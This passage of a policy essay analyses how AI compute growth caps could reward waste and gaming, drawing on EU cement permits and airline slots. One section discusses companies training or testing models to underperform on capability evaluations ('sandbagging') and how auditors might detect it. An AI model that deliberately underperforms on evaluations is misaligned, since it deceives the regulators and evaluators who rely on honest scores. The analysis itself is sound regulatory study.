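The theory of planners who can't commit also applies in reverse to a growth cap. A firm that leaves allowance unused shows the regulator that it can manage with less, just as an efficient factory shows the planner that it can produce more. If the regulator responds by cutting allowances, firms that need little compute will imitate firms that need a lot. Every firm then uses its full allowance, and the regulator can no longer tell from the records which firms needed it.

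A schedule that depends only on a past baseline should prevent this, but Leader must believe the schedule will last. Suppose Leader sees a 10% chance that a future Congress will cut allowances to match what firms have been using. Using one extra unit then has an expected value of about $24 million. That is enough to justify keeping idle chips running, or a $100 million run that is worth only $80 million, but not a worthless run on rented chips.

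Regulators could therefore cause some waste just by remarking in public that firms don't seem to need their full allowances.

### Models that underperform in tests

When a good result leads to a tighter limit, companies have an incentive to underperform, as Soviet managers did. The AI Futures Project, which wants compute limits to tighten as measured capabilities rise, warns that companies might deliberately make their models do worse on tests of AI research ability. Researchers call this *sandbagging*.

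Suppose a law caps research at 15% of a company's compute and lowers the cap to 10% if its best model passes a certain score. In the first year of the cap, Leader would be allowed 74 units if its best model stayed below that score and 49 if it passed. At $50 million a unit, staying below is worth about $1.2 billion a year.

A Soviet manager had to give up real output to look unproductive. Leader gives up much less by sandbagging, because it can keep using its model's full ability in private. Sandbagging is also worse for safety than actually holding back research, as the rule intends, because it slows only the firm's test scores and not its progress.

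The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They could train the model further on AI research tasks, since a model with a hidden ability should then improve suspiciously fast. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained a model to underperform. Including some private benchmarks would make the overall score harder to game.

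These methods seem likely to catch a model trained to fail, but they may work less well against a firm that just makes little effort during the test, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time. To prevent this, evaluators would need to run the tests themselves and have enough compute and expertise to get the model's best performance. A firm that advertises excellent performance to customers would also struggle to explain poor scores to a regulator, though this check doesn't apply to models it never sells.

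Amodei's waiting period has a milder form of the same problem, because a firm could avoid the wait by showing that its new model is barely better than the last.

Safety research could also suffer from a ratchet. The AI Futures Project would start its minimum for published safety research at perhaps 5% of compute and raise it to around 25% only once the research seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. A company that wanted to keep the minimum low would have a reason to produce disappointing safety research, or research that mostly improved capabilities. The incentive is weaker if one minimum applies to the whole industry, because a single company's poor results may not stop the increase. But with only three or so frontier companies, each would have a noticeable influence.

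### The direction of each kind of rule

| Rule | How a firm can influence its limit | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 150% of last year's use | More use raises the next allowance | Wasteful research |
| Schedule based on a past baseline | It can't, unless the law changes | Little, if firms trust the schedule |
| Research limited to 15% of current compute | More total compute raises the limit at once | Buying compute for any purpose |
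| Compute limits that tighten as measured capability rises | High scores lower the limit | Underperformance in tests |
| Fixed capability limit for models that help with research | A high score rules the model out | Underperformance near the limit |
| Research only with models at least nine months old | An earlier completion date makes a model usable sooner | Declaring models finished too early |
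| Maximum level of assessed risk | A lower risk estimate permits more | Models that look weaker or safer than they are |
| Safety minimum that rises after good results | Good results raise the minimum | Disappointing safety research |

Only rules that use one period's result to set later limits produce a ratchet effect in the strict sense. A fixed capability limit, for example, gives a firm the same reason to score badly every year, but a low score this year doesn't make next year's limit looser.

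Regulators might combine the first and fourth rules, so that use raises the allowance and measured capability lowers it. Leader would then have a reason to run worthless experiments and to hide what the useful ones achieved. Suppose 20 of its 100 units of compute go to worthless experiments, and its tests show only half of the real improvement in its models. The recorded improvement per unit of compute would then be 40% of what useful research achieves. Regulators who used those records to decide how fast the cap should rise would think extra compute was much less dangerous than it is.

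## Choosing how allowances are updated

Basing allowances on last year's use rewards waste, while a fixed path from an old baseline keeps raising a firm's allowance even if its needs shrink. Other updating rules fall between these two.

### Six rules and one slack year

Suppose Leader's baseline is 100 units and its allowance is 150 in year 1 and 225 in year 2. It uses all 150 in year 1. In year 2 a line of research fails, leaving it with good uses for only 120 units. From year 3 it again wants everything it can get. Regulators could set its later allowances in six ways:

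- The fixed path raises the baseline by 50% a year, whatever Leader does.
- The last-year rule allows 150% of the previous year's use.
- The three-year rule allows a multiple of average use over the previous three years.
- The highest-use rule allows 150% of the most that Leader has ever used in a year.
- The industry rule sets next year's total at 150% of what all three firms used, and divides it by their baseline shares.
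- The review rule follows the fixed path for three years, then scales it down to the share of its total allowance that Leader used.

The three-year rule needs a correction. After use of 100, 150 and 225 units, the average is 158.3, and 1.5 times that is 237.5, not the 337.5 that 50% growth would give. Without a correction, a law that promised 50% growth would in the long run allow about 23%. The right multiple for steady growth at rate g is

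3 × (1 + g) / (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)²)

which is 2.13 when g is 50%. Regulators also need figures for the years before the baseline year. Leader really used 10 and 32 units in those years, which would give it a first allowance of only 101. The simulation uses 44 and 67 instead, as if Leader had already been growing by 50% a year.

The table shows what happens after the slack year, assuming that every firm uses its full allowance from year 3. The fifth column shows how much more allowance Leader would get over years 3 to 5 if it wasted one extra unit in year 2. The last column assumes instead that Leader never needs more than 120 units again.

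| Rule | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Reward for one wasted unit | Year 5 if need stays at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | 338 | 506 | 759 | 0 | 759 |
| Last year's use | 180 | 270 | 405 | 7.1 | 180 |
| Three-year average | 263 | 379 | 541 | 4.0 | 256 |
| Highest use so far | 225 | 338 | 506 | 0 up to 150 units of use, then 7.1 | 225 |
| Industry total | 245 | 367 | 551 | 4.2 | 265 |
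| Review after year 3 | 338 | 432 | 647 | 1.8 | 416 |

Under the last-year rule, one slack year leaves Leader 47% below the fixed path, or about a year and a half of growth behind, for as long as the cap lasts. Under the three-year rule, the loss settles at about 27%. It persists after the slack year drops out of the average because smaller allowances in years 3 and 4 hold down Leader's use, which then lowers the later averages.

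The highest-use rule protects Leader only from falling below the 150 units it used in year 1. The first 30 wasted units gain Leader no allowance, and each one after that gains as much as under the last-year rule. Leader would therefore waste either nothing or all 105 spare units. Wasting them all would cost $10.5 billion at $100 million a unit. At the lower value of permission, $50 million a year, it would preserve allowance worth about $17.9 billion.

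The industry rule discourages waste better among small firms than large ones. Entrant would gain only 0.4 units by wasting one, but Leader has 59% of the total and keeps most of what it adds. The rule is also unfair to Second, whose year 3 allowance falls from 202.5 to 147 because Leader had a bad year. Regulators could instead base each firm's growth only on what the other firms used. Leader would then gain nothing from waste, but Second could cut Leader's next allowance by 2.1 units for each unit it left unused, without reducing its own next allowance.

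With the 20% discount rate used earlier, one wasted unit in year 2 is worth $238 million to Leader under the last-year rule, $140 million under the industry rule and $132 million under the three-year rule. All three exceed the unit's $100 million cost, so Leader would profit even from a worthless run if it were sure of needing the allowance later. Under the review rule the unit is worth $56 million, so the research would have to be worth at least $44 million to cover the rest of the cost. Running idle chips costs about $11 million a unit, so it is profitable under the review rule too.

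The fixed path does worst in the last column. In year 5 Leader could raise its research from 120 units to 759, more than sixfold, under a law meant to limit growth to 50%. Regulators could add a second limit of three times the previous year's use. This would bind only if Leader had used less than half its allowance, so ordinary slack would not reduce what it could use the next year. But a firm that expected to use less than half would again have a reason to waste compute.

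### Cement plants and other use-it-or-lose-it rules

European cement makers faced a similar 50% threshold. From 2013, a plant in the EU carbon market got its full free permits only if its clinker output in the previous year had been at least half its historical level. Clinker is the baked limestone and clay that makers grind into cement. A plant producing 25% to 50% of its historical level got half its permits, one at 10% to 25% got a quarter, and one below 10% got none.

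Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, give the example of a plant with a historical output of 1 million tonnes of clinker that would normally make 400,000. By making another 100,000 tonnes, it doubles its free permits, a gain of €2.9 million. The permits for the extra emissions cost €0.64 million. This gaming is profitable if the plant loses less than the remaining €2.26 million on making and selling the extra clinker.

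To measure how often this happened, Branger and colleagues used emissions to infer the output of 246 plants in 2012, the first year that counted. They compared it with the output predicted from earlier trends, cement demand and each plant's characteristics. Their central estimate is 6.4 million tonnes of unnecessary clinker, about 5% of EU output, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 10.2 million. In Greece, where demand had collapsed, they estimate that the rule raised output by 56%.

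Those figures depend on the predicted output and on the assumption that the permit rules didn't affect cement prices or consumption. The pattern across plants is more convincing. In countries with weak demand, many plants ran just above the 25% and 50% marks in 2012, while the predicted output had no such clusters. The researchers estimate that 50 plants in these countries should have lost permits, but only 20 did. They found no clear increase in output in countries with stronger demand, where few plants were near a threshold.

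The companies also had to find a use for the clinker. Net clinker exports from the weak-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, and some makers put more clinker into their cement. Others moved production between plants. One Greek company raised production at one plant from about 34% of its historical level to 49% and cut it at another from 77% to 66%, according to an approximate measure based on emissions. If regulators gave each of an AI developer's data centres or subsidiaries its own allowance, the developer could also shift work between them, so regulators should apply the rule to the whole company.

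Branger and colleagues would replace the thresholds with permits in proportion to output. By their figures, that would have cut the sector's free permits by 32%, compared with 4% under the thresholds. This advice doesn't apply to a growth cap. In their example, an extra tonne of clinker would have required 0.8 permits and brought back about 0.72, so producing an unneeded tonne would still have lost money. Under the last-year rule, each unit of compute Leader uses brings 1.5 units of allowance, so it gets back more than it used.

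Government offices have a related problem with budgets that expire. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or about 9% of the annual total. Information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings, which suggests that the surge wasn't just careful officials spending money they had reserved for emergencies. This is good evidence of poor spending before a deadline but weaker evidence of a ratchet, since officials would have had a reason to spend expiring money even if their next budget didn't depend on it.

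Airlines at congested airports normally keep a take-off or landing slot for the next season only if they used it at least 80% of the time. A daily flight over a 30-week season must therefore operate on at least 168 of 210 days. An airline that has flown 160 times has a strong reason to fly eight more, even with nearly empty planes. Regulators suspended or lowered the threshold during the Covid-19 pandemic for this reason. Lufthansa still said it would have to operate about 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to keep its slots. The European Commission disputed this, and airlines that wanted looser rules had a reason to give a high figure.

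Under a growth cap, an 80% rule would reduce waste but not end it. Suppose regulators treated any firm that used 80% of its allowance as having used all of it, and gave any other firm 150% of its actual use. If Leader needed 180 of its 225 units, it would waste nothing. If it needed 120, it could protect its full allowance by wasting 60 units instead of 105. Wasting those 60 units would cost $6 billion and preserve allowance worth about $25 billion. A firm closer to the threshold would have an even stronger reason to cheat.

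### How updating raises permit prices

Economists have worked out when updating does harm in emissions trading. *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Lange and Böhringer, 2003; working paper, published as a journal article in 2005) uses a two-period model. Firms know in the first period that their emissions will affect their free permits in the second.

If a small country's firms trade in a large outside market, they can't affect the permit price. Suppose the price is €20, and each tonne a firm emits today earns it half a permit next year. With a 10% discount rate, emitting a tonne costs the firm only about €11 overall. It won't spend €15 to avoid a tonne, although its country could sell the spare permit for €20. In this case the best rule doesn't base allowances on what firms did in the first period.

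The result changes in a closed market, where total emissions are fixed and the firms' own trading sets the permit price. If every firm earns permits for its emissions at the same rate, each wants to emit more, and together they bid up the price until emissions fit the total again. Each firm then makes the same cuts as before. Lange and Böhringer find that the best rule can then give each firm permits in proportion to its earlier emissions, plus an amount that no firm can influence.

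But permits become expensive. If c is the cost of avoiding the last tonne, λ the number of permits a firm earns next year by emitting a tonne now, and r the discount rate, a steady permit price is

c / (1 − λ/(1 + r))

With c at €20 and r at 10%, the price is about €24 when λ is 0.2, €37 when it is 0.5 and €110 when it is 0.9. This fits the simulations in Rosendahl's *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, which show that the price is probably several times the cost of cutting emissions unless regulators auction a significant share of permits or give them out as a lump sum.

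*Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating* (Rosendahl, 2008) also shows that the efficient outcome may be impossible if the cost of cutting emissions rises too fast. If firms expect permits to be much more valuable next year, the half permit they earn for next year by polluting today may be worth more to them than a whole permit saved now.

A growth cap using the last-year rule doesn't meet the conditions for harmless updating, because its total isn't fixed. When all three firms waste compute, all three allowances rise. The price formula also fails, because λ is 1.5 and a firm that uses one unit of allowance gets more than one back. If regulators want some updating, they could fix the industry's total in law and let recent use determine only a small part of each firm's share. High allowance prices would still be a problem for a firm like Entrant that needed to buy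 allowances.

### Review dates and broken promises

The fixed path removes the reward for waste only if Leader expects it to last. *Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency* (Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats, 2005) contrasts most US emissions programmes, which fixed a historical baseline for up to thirty years, with the European market, which allocated permits for three years and then for five. It warns that the possibility of a new baseline creates perverse incentives. The operator of a European power station could reasonably guess in 2005 that the station's emissions would affect the next allocation, and the Commission did use that year's data.

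The timing and strength of the renewed incentive to waste depend on which years regulators review. If they look only at year 3, Leader gains nothing from waste in years 1 and 2, but in year 3 it gains as much as under the last-year rule. If they look at all three years together, as in the simulation, Leader gains less from waste but does so from year 1. Even a 30% chance that regulators will switch to setting allowances at 150% of year 3's use gives each extra unit used that year an expected value of about $71 million.

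The law could forbid reviewers from considering a firm's own use and require them to change every path by the same percentage. This would protect small firms fairly well, but Leader makes up so much of the industry that a general adjustment would still partly reflect what Leader did.

Congress could also break the promise. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the same problem with a reform that would let agencies keep unspent money. Agencies would probably reject the reform unless Congress committed not to cut their later budgets in response.

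Rigid paths may be less credible than flexible ones. If Leader's allowance reached six times its need, everyone would expect regulators to cut it, whatever the law said. felipecalerof suggests forecasting progress and setting a trajectory in advance, which would apply unless a central body overrode it. An unlimited power to override would amount to a review that could come at any time. A narrow power, such as one to tighten every cap by up to 10% after a serious accident, would give firms much less reason to guess how their own use might affect the decision.

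### Higher caps for approved safety cases

felipecalerof would also raise a company's research cap if it had an approved safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that it could manage the risks of faster progress. Safety research would then earn a company more compute for all its research, which gives it a reason to do more of this work than customers would pay for. This is a better thing to reward than last year's use.

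If approval raised Leader's year 1 allowance by 20%, from 150 units to 180, the extra 30 units would be worth $1.5 billion that year at the lower value of permission. Leader could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars on making its models safer, or on persuading assessors that they were already safe. The AI Futures Project thinks regulation by assessed risk is the best option if governments can do it well, but it expects companies to press assessors to find that their AIs aren't risky. It says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. Badly run assessments could also displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

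The project would have several outside organisations assess each company and would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk of a catastrophe at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.5%. If Leader persuaded only the assessor with the highest estimate to lower it to 1.5%, the average would fall to 1%, which the project gives as an example of a maximum. Regulators could make this harder by choosing and paying the assessors themselves and publishing each estimate. Using the median instead would reduce the effect of pressure on one assessor, but it would also disregard an assessor who had correctly seen a danger that the others missed.

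A safety increase shouldn't become permanent by accident. Under the last-year rule, if Leader used its temporary 180 units, it would receive 270 the next year instead of 225, even if assessors had withdrawn their approval. Regulators should keep the increase separate from the path, so that Leader gets 180 units in year 1 but returns to the path's 225 in year 2 unless assessors approve a new case. Regulators would then have to refuse Leader 45 units it had probably planned to use, and Leader would fight hard to keep them.

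Approval also comes before anyone knows whether it was justified. If the assessors are wrong, regulators can lower the next allowance, but Leader keeps the model. The AI Futures Project adds that rewarding low risk in the near future may do little for research into long-term problems. Small increases that expire after a year seem worth trying, but doubling the cap would depend too heavily on judgements that nobody yet knows how to make reliably.

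### Adjusting to hardware and other outside measures

Regulators could instead adjust every path based on something no single firm controls, such as how much computing a dollar buys. When chips improve faster than expected, raising the limit a little would slow the growth of the overhang.

Suppose the law sets a cap that grows by 50% a year, forecasts that computing per dollar will improve by 40% a year, and adjusts the cap's growth rate by half of any difference from that forecast. If chips improve by 60% a year, the cap grows by 60% a year. If they improve by 20%, it grows by 40%. Over five years, 60% growth would take Leader's cap from 100 units to 1,049, compared with 759 at 50%. Leader's own use would have almost no effect on the growth rate, so it would have little reason to waste compute.

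The measure isn't completely independent of the cap. If years of limits on research slowed hardware progress, as felipecalerof thinks they might, the formula would tighten the cap in response to a slowdown the cap had caused. A firm that designs its own chips could also affect the figures, for example by keeping a fast new chip out of the published comparisons. Regulators could reduce this problem by using the prices that many ordinary customers pay for computing.

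People also disagree about which way the cap should be adjusted. Someone worried about enforcement would raise it when chips get cheaper. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would not permit more research just because chips were cheaper, and would want to lower the cap when better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP. Nardo's footprint measure corrects for algorithmic progress, but firms know far more than regulators about their unpublished algorithms and would have a strong reason to hide improvements that lowered their limits.

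An outside measure corrects only for changes that affect the whole industry, so it would not have adjusted for Leader's failed research in year 2. Regulators might accept that, because adjusting for each firm's misfortune would require them to examine what each firm did.

### Recognising runs that only protect an allowance

Wherever use affects later allowances, auditors have to look for experiments whose main purpose is to be counted. If firms kept the logs that Larsen and Dean propose, auditors would have better records than for the baseline year. They could look for several signs, though each has an innocent explanation:

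| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Research rises late in the year and stops just above a threshold | New chips arrived, or a product deadline was close |
| A run is far larger than the small trials before it seemed to justify | The method might work only at large scale |
| Staff who manage capacity requested the run, and no research team did | They also schedule honest work |
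| Nobody opened the results or used the model | The run failed early |
| The same experiment ran dozens of times | Researchers were measuring random variation |
| Idle compute almost disappears when the allowance is in danger | The company improved its scheduling |

Large runs are especially hard to judge. felipecalerof notes that researchers can test some new training methods only at the scale of frontier models, so an expensive failure may be the result of good research.

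By checking when a firm uses its units, auditors would catch only a firm that hadn't planned ahead. If Leader needed 10 units a month and waited until the end of September to protect its allowance of 225, it would have to use 45 a month for the rest of the year. Auditors would notice that, and Leader probably wouldn't have enough chips. A firm that planned ahead would use about 19 a month all year, so there would be no surge to find. Cement researchers could look for clusters among hundreds of plants, but with three AI firms, auditors would have to compare months, teams and data centres within each company.

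It would help if researchers filed a short plan before any very large run, giving the question, the reason for the size and who would use the answer. Auditors could examine a random sample a few months later. A dishonest firm could write plausible plans, but it would need researchers to sign them, and any signer might later talk to a regulator.

Auditors could remove the reward for waste without proving fraud by leaving doubtful runs out of the figure that determines the next allowance. They could keep fines for cases with strong evidence of intent. At the lower value of permission, and if Leader is sure of needing the allowance, a worthless unit under the last-year rule costs $100 million and earns $238 million. The chance of exclusion would therefore have to be above 58% to make waste unprofitable, or about 95% for idle chips. Audits are unlikely to be that accurate, and auditors who tried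 to reach those rates would also exclude many honest experiments that failed.
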